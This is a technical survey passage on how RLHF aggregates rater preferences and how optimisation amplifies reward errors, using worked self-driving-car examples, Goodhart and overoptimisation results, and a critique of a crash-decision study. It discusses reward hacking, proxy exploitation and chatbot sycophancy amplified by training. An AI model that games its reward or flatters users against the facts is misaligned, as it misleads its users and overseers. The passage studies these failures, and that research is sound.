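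Averaged weights can be manipulated in the same way. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction just enough to make the average match the majority's true arrow. If the minority is 30% of the people and its arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the majority reports an arrow 25.4 degrees further from the minority's than its true one. The minority then wins none of the disputed cases. The same is true whenever each group settles on a single report and neither could gain by changing it. When the groups are nearly opposite and similar in size, the reports never settle. People don't have to coordinate their reports, provided they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

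How much a developer should worry about dishonest ratings depends on who is rating. A paid rater scoring trajectories has little reason to lie and can't see the other ratings. A public consultation on how cars should treat cyclists would attract organised groups that have a reason to lie and can see how others are rating.

Some rules remove the incentive to lie. Under random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Lying can only hurt the person who lies, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. Taking the median of each weight also discourages individuals from lying, but Feffer and colleagues found that, in the two-group model, it decides every disputed case in the majority's favour even when everyone is honest.

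Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found another problem with random dictatorship. If a small group cares enormously about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, random dictatorship will usually pick someone from the majority, and there is no limit to how much worse the result can be than the best average. None of the four sets of real preferences they examined, which included Moral Machine choices and kidney allocation, had this structure, and the loss in them was limited.

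They also show that under some conditions, raters can't gain by lying to ordinary pooled RLHF. This holds when raters always choose the option they prefer, utilities are weighted sums of known features, and the system faces the same pairs of options the raters saw. The system must also choose between them at random, with the probabilities the fitted model predicts. Its overall effect on people is then the same as if a randomly picked rater had made each decision. A car trained to take the highest-scoring of three manoeuvres does not choose this way, so the majority on the bend would still gain by lying if the minority stayed honest.

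### What a comparison leaves out

The majority's choice and the compromise both ignore how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. But for the low-income minority, that information might determine whether they can afford to go. Every answer counts equally, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

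More data does not help, because a choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose a new rule would give half the raters in one city a gain of 3 units of benefit and the other half a loss of 1. In another city, half would gain 1 and the other half would lose 3. On average, the rule would help raters in the first city and harm those in the second. Raters who always choose what is better for them would split evenly in both, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish the cities.

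A Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by average utility in one common case, where people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. This may hold when raters judge how smooth a lane change was, but it does not hold when they split into two camps with opposed views about steering at people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model return a spread of scores for each option, which is wide when raters judged it by different standards. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68%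 to 66%. Developers can use the spread to detect disagreement among raters, but not to establish whose view should prevail.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that the training method produces. They take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the training method always does as well as the best permitted policy, and a distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people get a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

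In their model each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with the gap between two utilities multiplied by κ. This number, the choice sharpness, sets how reliably people's choices follow their own utilities. If each person answers one question, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ / 2) × (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ))

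when there are many options, however many people answer. This is 1.08 at κ = 1, about 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10. The same limit applies with several questions per person to any rule that rarely picks an option that loses every straight vote, and both RLHF and Borda are such rules.

More reliable raters make things worse because they make fewer mistakes, and mistakes help show how much a rater cares. Someone who often wavers between two options probably doesn't care much, but at high κ people give the same firm answer whether they care a little or a lot.

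Gölz and colleagues prove the limit with an example population, with κ set to 10. For 9% of people, one special option has a utility of 1 and every other option has a utility of 0. For the other 91%, the special option has a utility of 0 and every other option has a utility of 0.02. The minority almost always chooses the special option, while the majority slightly favours the others. These effects cancel, so every pair of options splits the raters evenly. The special option's average utility is 0.09, about five times the others' average of 0.018, but this difference doesn't show up in the data.

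RLHF can lose more than this unavoidable amount. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the base policy, RLHF produces a policy that always chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is between roughly κ and a multiple of κ². With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

The exponential case needs three options, a, b and c. At κ = 10, suppose that almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two options at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and c nearly always wins. It loses to b slightly more often than to a, because the minority always chooses b. If c appears more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, these rare losses outweigh the direct comparisons of a with b, and b gets a higher score than a. Now suppose that the base policy almost never chooses c and splits its choices evenly between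 a and b. The trained policy has to stay close to the base policy, so it can't switch to c, and training moves it from a to b. The average utility falls from about 0.05 to 0.0002, whereas moving to a would have raised it to 0.1, so the distortion is 500.

Gölz and colleagues point out that this depends on a large difference between the options in the comparisons and the options that the base policy chooses, and they left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) answers that question and attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch rather than to RLHF itself. Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by B, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an option's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the base policy. In a representative range of settings, the distortion is of order κB, apart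 from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is of order κ, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant. Their analysis assumes that the developer clips the rewards to a fixed range.

For RLHF in general, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. B is a logarithm, so even a ten-thousandfold mismatch makes B only about 9. But matching the data to the base policy is awkward in a safety-critical system. A base policy that imitates good drivers hardly ever swerves hard, so the reward model would learn little about emergencies from matched comparisons. A developer who collects extra ratings of emergency manoeuvres recreates the mismatch.

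### Voting without scores

Other voting rules avoid some of these problems. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't score each option, but trains a policy whose choices raters would prefer to any rival policy's at least half the time. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the unavoidable limit for any population, base policy or choice of pairs to compare.

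On the bend, Nash learning would pick staying, which beats both alternatives in a straight vote, and adding or removing the swerve to the right would not change that choice. When no option beats all the others, Nash learning chooses among several at random. Suppose a third of raters rank staying, left, right, another third rank left, right, staying, and the rest rank right, staying, left. Two thirds then prefer staying to left, two thirds prefer left to right, and two thirds prefer right to staying. Nash learning would choose each manoeuvre a third of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit would give all three the same score, so training would leave the base policy unchanged and the car would act as it had learned to by imitating human drivers.

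Many people would find it monstrous to choose at random between lives, though a strict egalitarian might prefer it. But a regulator who saw a car splitting its choices three ways would know that the raters had not agreed, whereas the equal scores could also mean that the raters were indifferent.

A policy that does well on average can still serve a particular group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to groups. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, as cyclists and pensioners do. Given enough data, the method learns a policy that keeps distortion within the optimal limit for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite option and the policy is allowed to choose it, the group's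 distortion approaches 1. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

The method achieves this by treating groups differently, so it needs to know which group each person belongs to when the system is in use. That suits a chatbot, or a car's settings for how briskly it drives with a particular passenger. It doesn't work at the bend, where a single manoeuvre affects the safety of the passenger, the cyclists and the pedestrians.

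### Is average utility the right aim?

Distortion is defined with average utility as the true objective. The usual argument for this choice is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite. If society's preferences between risky prospects obey the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

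The theorem leaves the weights open. It also concerns utilities that describe how people choose between gambles, while a Bradley-Terry model infers utilities from how firmly people choose between outcomes presented as certain. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which uses widely accepted axioms to defend averaging, acknowledges in a footnote that its own utilities concern certain outcomes. A car chooses between gambles, such as a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 20% chance of hitting a wall. A person's firm preference for a scratched bumper over a broken headlight doesn't show how much risk of death they would accept to avoid either one.

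Averaging also allows many small benefits to outweigh a few very large losses. If losing your life counts as a loss of 1, a gain of 0.001 for each of a million people outweighs 999 deaths. This kind of trade is easier to accept in everyday driving, because nearly everyone who gains from slightly faster journeys also shares the slightly higher risk. Societies make it whenever they set a speed limit. It is much harder to accept when passengers gain and pedestrians die, or when the million people are raters who have only a mild opinion and aren't involved in the crash.

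Other aims give more weight to whoever does worst. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with an option worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the first option, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer who wants such a rule needs more than one comparison from each rater, because single answers cannot distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of rater, provided the developer records who gave which answers, so this precaution takes little extra effort.

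Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average utility while ensuring that no one falls below a set floor. This amounts mathematically to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, some people did worse than under random choices, whether the system maximised average utility, used pooled RLHF or imitated random dictatorship. Adding a floor prevented this, but higher floors reduced average utility more.

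For a car, such a floor could limit the risk any one person bears across all the car's decisions, but it could not guarantee that person's survival in a crash where somebody has to die. The floor also protects only people whose preferences the developer has measured, so a pedestrian who never took part would need some other protection.

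## How optimisation enlarges an error in the reward

The scoring errors described so far, from a missing passenger to a badly counted vote, harm nobody until a policy acts on them. How often a policy does so depends on the size of the error, how common the behaviour was before training, and the optimisation pressure β. A short calculation gives the exact relationship for the training objective introduced earlier.

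### The policy that training aims for

The objective was expected reward − KL(new policy, base policy) / β. The policy with the highest possible total takes each action's base probability, multiplies it by the exponential of β times the action's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability of a = base probability of a × exp(β × r(a)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's actions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study chatbots that agree with their users' false beliefs. Their proof takes the logarithm of the formula, solves for the score and substitutes the result into the objective. For any policy at all, this gives

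total = (log Z − KL(policy, ideal policy)) / β

where the ideal policy is the one in the formula. Log Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So the ideal policy has the highest total, and no other policy matches it.

In the example where the raters did not know about the car's passenger, the base policy stayed in lane 80% of the time, swerved into the cyclist 10% of the time and swerved into the wall 10% of the time. The learned scores for these outcomes were 0, −1 and 1. At β = 2, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 1, 0.14 and 7.4 before rescaling. The car then stays in lane 51.5% of the time, hits the cyclist 0.9% of the time and hits the wall 47.6% of the time. The policy considered earlier had shifted less far towards the wall, hitting it 40% of the time.

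According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), modern methods for refining language models generally optimise an objective with this solution, including methods that replace the raters with another language model.

When the scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit and two actions are equally common under the base policy, the ideal policy at β = 1 chooses between them in the same proportions as the fitted model predicts for the raters. If the model predicts that 73% of raters prefer one action, the car chooses that action over the other 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

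### When a behaviour grows

Let g be 1 for actions that show some behaviour, such as passing a cyclist too closely, and 0 for all others. The behaviour's frequency under the ideal policy is the base policy's average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the frequency under the base policy leaves

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the base policy's actions. Z is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when it is positively correlated, under the base policy, with the exponential weight. This is the central theorem of Shapira and colleagues. It applies to good and bad behaviour alike, and it needs only the learned scores and the base policy's habits.

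Training multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no behaviour by a ratio. The numerator is the average of exp(β × r) over the actions that show the behaviour, and the denominator is the average of the same quantity over the actions that don't.

Suppose a car passes cyclists too closely 5% of the time, and the reward model scores every close pass 1 and every wide pass 0. A close pass should score no more than 0, so its score is at least 1 too high. The odds of a close pass start at 5 to 95, and training multiplies them by exp(β).

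| β | Close passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (base policy) | 5% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 89% |

An error can do damage even when optimisation doesn't make the behaviour more common. If a close pass deserved −1 and got 0, its probability would stay at 5% at any β, whereas training on the right score would have cut it to 0.3% at β = 3. In general, overscoring a behaviour by e units multiplies the odds it would have had under correct scores by exp(β × e).

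Optimisation can make a behaviour common even if it is very rare in the base policy. With a one-unit advantage, a behaviour that starts at 5% of decisions reaches half of them at β = 2.9, and one that starts at one in a million does so at β = 13.8. Each tenfold reduction in the base rate raises the required β by only 2.3. But a behaviour that the base policy never shows stays at zero.

When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change in frequency is approximately

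β × p × (1 − p) × (mean score with the behaviour − mean score without it)

where p is the base rate. For the close passes at β = 1 this predicts 9.75% instead of 12.5%, so it underestimates the growth but gets the direction right. A tester can therefore predict the direction of a small amount of training by sampling actions from the base policy and comparing two averages, without training anything.

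Stronger optimisation can change the direction in which the policy shifts. In the earlier example of the bend with two cyclists, 55% of raters preferred staying in lane, but the fitted scores were 0 for staying, 0.53 for swerving left and −0.99 for swerving right. Suppose the base policy chooses each manoeuvre a third of the time.

| β | Stay | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
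| 0.4 | 34.4% | 42.5% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 32.6% | 55.3% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 93.4% | under 0.1% |

Staying scores 0 and the two swerves average −0.23, so by the small-β rule staying should become more common. It does at first, while the main change in the policy is fewer swerves to the right. But as the policy shifts towards swerving left, its average score rises above 0, and staying, now below average, becomes less common. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule: as β rises, the frequency of a behaviour changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's covariance with the score under the policy reached so far. The way the fit combined the votes gave left a modest advantage, but by β = 5 optimisation has made the car steer at the left-hand cyclist in 93% of such scenes, against the wishes of 55% of the raters.

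Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in mean scores to the raters. Only comparisons between an action with the behaviour and one without it can create the gap. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds of preferring the behaviour in those comparisons, so a behaviour can win most of them and still have the lower mean score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer nine in ten kinds of late braking to ordinary braking, but only 2% prefer the tenth kind, which nearly hits someone. Late braking wins 54% of comparisons, but its mean score is slightly lower than ordinary braking's because the near-unanimous rejections of the tenth kind pull the average down. Optimisation at β = 1 still makes late braking more common overall. The nine tolerable kinds increase and the tenth almost disappears, which is probably what everyone wanted. A tester who counted only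 "late braking" would see an amplified fault, so the result depends on how finely the tester defines the behaviour.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Some systems use a reward model without retraining the policy. They draw N candidate actions from the base policy and carry out the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. For example, a driving system might propose several trajectories and drive the top-scoring one.

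Increasing N increases the optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour's frequency is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's actions that score no higher than the action in question. The change therefore depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

Under best-of-N, if every close pass scores higher than every wide one, the car makes a close pass unless all N candidates are wide. If 5% of candidates are close passes, the car makes one 51% of the time with 14 candidates and 96% with 64. A reward advantage of 0.01 has the same effect here as an advantage of 1. Under exponential reweighting at β = 3, an advantage of 0.01 would raise close passes only from 5% to 5.1%. A developer who has shown that a reward model's errors are small has therefore shown little about how it will perform in best-of-N.

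### Rare extreme scores

The exponential weight grows so fast with the score that a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which weak optimisation increases a behaviour because its mean score is higher, but strong optimisation reduces it because a few of the other actions score very high. The reverse case, in which weak optimisation reduces a behaviour and strong optimisation increases it, is more worrying for safety.

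Suppose 5% of a car's manoeuvres are dangerous before training. The reward model gives every safe manoeuvre 1 and nearly every dangerous one 0, but it mistakenly gives 5 to one dangerous manoeuvre in a hundred, perhaps because of an odd camera angle. Dangerous manoeuvres score 0.05 on average and safe ones score 1, so the reward model looks excellent. At β = 0.5, dangerous manoeuvres fall from 5% to 3.4% of the total, and at β = 1 they are still below 5%. At β = 2 they make up 61%, and nearly all of them are manoeuvres that were mistakenly given 5, which made up one manoeuvre in 2,000 before training.

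Whether the KL penalty can limit this depends on how quickly extreme scores become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence of the base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

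Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The base policy then gets a score above 1,000 once in a billion actions. A policy that does so once in a hundred actions, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains about 15 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gets a score above a million once in 100,000 actions, it also gains about 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112. With the heavy-tailed scores, the reweighting formula has no solution, because Z is infinite for every β above zero.

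These policies behave almost exactly like the base policy, so the reward rises sharply while the true benefit stays the same. That is already a failure for a chatbot, but a car approaching this limit could be worse than its base policy, because one decision in a hundred would be a manoeuvre selected for its implausibly high score.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose a reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, scoring very good and very bad driving perfectly but mediocre driving with noise that averages zero. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre driving with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings the true quality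 back to average.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a finer classification that compares the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used two open language reward models to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with abnormally high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and nobody has shown that reward models for driving behave the same way.

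A bounded reward rules out the extreme case, and the 0-to-10 ratings in Waymo's dataset are bounded. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a reward can introduce a new mis-specification, as in a trading system that ignores huge losses because they count no more than moderate ones. The driving score with a floor at 4 has the same defect. The heavy-tail result depends only on the upper tail, so a developer could cap high scores without setting a minimum for low ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead. It shows that a Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in rare actions more severely, keeps the reward bounded for a broad class of heavy tails.

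### Proxies that no one can exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely when an imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising a policy's expected proxy reward cannot lower its expected true reward.

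Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to the owner. If the robot follows a fixed plan, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, even though it overlooks the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. Rewarding the three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both.

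Even the first proxy can be hacked once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise scores 0.5 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0. On the true reward, the first robot still scores 0.5, but the second scores 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all randomised policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. They conclude that learned rewards are perhaps better used as aids to training than as specifications to maximise.

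This result rules out a perfect guarantee, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two reward models, because almost every learned reward is hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative, since a reward counts as hackable if any harmful pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other.

### Low average error is not enough

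Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a post summarising their paper, asked when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's, scaled so that 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst.

A small enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data covers every action in every situation, but the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the frequency of the rarest action. For example, in a single decision where one action makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about seven millionths of the reward's range. If that rare action is the worst one, a reward model that scores it as high as the best action and is right about everything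 else has an average error of only one ten-thousandth of the range. A policy that maximises the score can then choose the worst action every time.

The KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the base policy chooses a disastrous action with probability one in a million, and β is 1. By the reweighting formula, the optimised policy will choose that action half the time if the reward model overscores it by about 14 units relative to everything else. That error adds only about 14 millionths of a unit to the average error under the base policy. If the action were a thousand times rarer, the overscoring needed would rise only to 21 units, and its contribution to the average would fall to 21 billionths. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for RLHF: if every situation has some bad action that the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to choose, a reward model can predict raters'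 choices almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy.

Sometimes no dataset is good enough. If there are a hundred entirely different ways of driving badly, at least one makes up no more than 1% of any dataset. A reward model could be wrong about that one and still have an average error of about 1%. More data of the same kind won't solve this, though collecting examples of particular dangers can deal with them.

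### The rise and fall of true reward

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example that can be worked by hand. A base policy produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The learned reward, which is the proxy, combines acceptability with a spurious signal that the odd output triggers, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reweighting formula then gives the average reward and average acceptability at each strength of optimisation.

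| β | Odd output | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

(The values of β are large because the scores differ by only hundredths.) At first, training moves the policy from the mediocre ordinary output to the good one, and both measures improve. Once the mediocre output has gone, the policy can raise the learned reward further only by producing the odd output. The true reward can therefore fall even though the learned reward was positively correlated with acceptability under the base policy.

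Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models, and they then optimised policies on the proxies while tracking the gold score. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

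- best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The policy loses all its gains at twice the distance at which the gold score peaks under the first formula, and at 2.7 times that distance under the second. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-N, which they chose using data for N up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

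Independent random noise can't explain the fall. If the true score and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, the true score keeps rising on average, half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to policies producing outputs that the proxy's training data did not cover. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from their theorems and suggest that the errors depend on the true utility.

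The curves show errors that arise in learning from labels, but not errors from labels that misstate what people want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Raters with omission bias, or a diagram that leaves out a passenger, would add to the gap, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that adjust the policy directly on preference pairs, so skipping the reward model, as much driving research does, doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, the best possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

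√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, using both best-of-N and exponential reweighting. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains closely and far better than M or its square root did, though in several tests log M itself fitted about as well.

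Collecting more ratings adds little safety. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. A developer who trains longer without collecting more ratings will at some point be optimising the proxy's mistakes.

### What idealised results can predict

One can fairly object that none of these results describes a real training run. Skalse and colleagues and Fluri and colleagues prove that bad cases exist but do not show that they are likely. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Kwa and colleagues' version of the heavy-tail theorem for RLHF assumes that each action has only one possible result,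 which is true of adding a word to a text but not of braking on a wet road.

Some real systems, such as the one built by Mbrice and colleagues, also have no KL penalty and therefore no fixed β. The length of training then has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The worst-case results are most useful for checking claims of safety, because they show that a low average error, a KL penalty or a large set of ratings does not by itself establish that a policy is safe. The covariance condition goes further by predicting whether a particular behaviour will increase or decrease, and an experiment can prove that prediction wrong.

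Shapira and colleagues ran such an experiment on chatbots. For each of several thousand questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that held to the facts, and scored them with open reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher mean score. They then applied best-of-N to a different chatbot. As N grew, it agreed with users more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. So the gap in mean scores predicted the direction of change, even for a policy that had not supplied the responses used to measure it. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in style, since the two sets of responses came from different instructions. (Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop a behaviour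 from growing, and other researchers have since tried the rule on a robot.)

The prediction is least reliable for rare, dangerous actions, where a safety engineer most needs it. In the car example with mistaken scores of 5, the wrongly scored manoeuvres made up one in 2,000 actions under the base policy, so a random sample of 128 actions would contain none of them 94% of the time. A tester who compared mean scores in such a sample would predict that training will make dangerous manoeuvres rarer, and a trial run at β = 0.5 would confirm that prediction.

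## Experiments in which a flawed signal changed what a system did

The reweighting formula shows how a flaw in people's judgements could turn into a common behaviour. To show that this happens, researchers have to find the flaw in both the raters' answers and the reward fitted to them, then measure how often the behaviour occurs with and without training on that reward. For a safety-critical system, they also have to check whether the behaviour hurts anyone. The crash study by Mbrice and colleagues comes close to meeting these requirements, because it has raters, a reward model and a policy in one system.

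### A car that never swerved left

Mbrice and colleagues designed the Ethical Decision Head to take over from a car's ordinary driving software when braking can't prevent a collision. They wrote 200 such scenarios and a codebook of fixed rules that gives the casualty-minimising manoeuvre in each. That manoeuvre was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying in lane in 60 and swerving right in 40. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing.

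In one version of the training, 70% of the reward came from the Bradley-Terry model of the two raters' choices and 30% came from a base reward for keeping to safety constraints. The other version used only the environment's own reward. The policy trained with the raters chose the casualty-minimising manoeuvre in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). Without the raters, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

These figures are not quite comparable, because 42.5% is the test accuracy after two million training steps, while 90.3% is the best value reached during training. The 90.3% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40, 160 or 200. With 40 test cases, the 95% confidence interval around 42.5% runs from about 29% to 58%, which is still far below 90%. A car that ignored the scene and always swerved left would score 50% on the full set, and one that always stayed in lane would score 30%, so the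 test accuracy alone can't distinguish the trained policy from either.

The policy trained with the raters did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, including the 160 it had trained on. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of correct answers as the full set, swerving left was correct in 20 of them. The policy would then have got 17 of the other 20 right, and 20 of its 23 errors would have come from never swerving left.

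A small error in the reward could have caused this, because during testing the policy always took its most probable manoeuvre. If it had given swerving left a 45% chance and another manoeuvre 55% in every scene, it would never have swerved left.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the result to the raters' morals. In their interpretation, the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to actively redirecting harm, the reward model learned this preference, and the policy learned ethics "as humans live it". They connect the result to omission bias, but that bias should make a policy reluctant to swerve in either direction, and this one often swerved right. On the same assumption about the test cases, staying was correct in only 12 of them, so at least five of the 17 correct answers were swerves to the right.

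Self-sacrifice doesn't explain the errors well either. The paper reports that the policy chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios. But left was the correct answer in exactly half, so a policy that avoided left for any reason would depart from the codebook at least that often. The codebook also counts only pedestrian casualties, although the paper elsewhere describes the aim as minimising total casualties. A car that killed its passengers to spare pedestrians would therefore agree with the codebook.

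The raters' supposed preference would also be unusual. Moral Machine users strongly preferred saving more lives and only weakly preferred staying on course. Two raters may well differ from those millions of users, but Mbrice and colleagues do not report how often the two chose each option. The evidence for the raters' preference is therefore mostly the behaviour of the policy, which is what the preference is supposed to explain.

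### Learned bias or learned noise?

The paper gives two incompatible explanations of what went wrong. According to the discussion, the raters' bias "propagates faithfully" to the policy, and the result is not a failure of the model. But one graph shows the learned reward levelling off while the true reward keeps falling, and its caption attributes the gap to "overfitting to human preference noise". The raters would approve of what the car does if the reward model had learned their real bias, but they might be horrified if it had learned accidents of a small sample.

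The remedies differ too. More answers from the same people would correct overfitting, but would only make a model of their bias more precise. These experiments would help to separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | If the model learned a bias | If it overfitted noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the same raters to compare the policy's manoeuvre with the casualty-minimising one in new scenes | They usually prefer the policy's | They usually prefer the other, or split |
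| Fit separate reward models to two halves of their answers | Both models mark left down | The models disagree about what to mark down |
| Collect many more answers from them and retrain | The policy still avoids left | The policy starts to swerve left |

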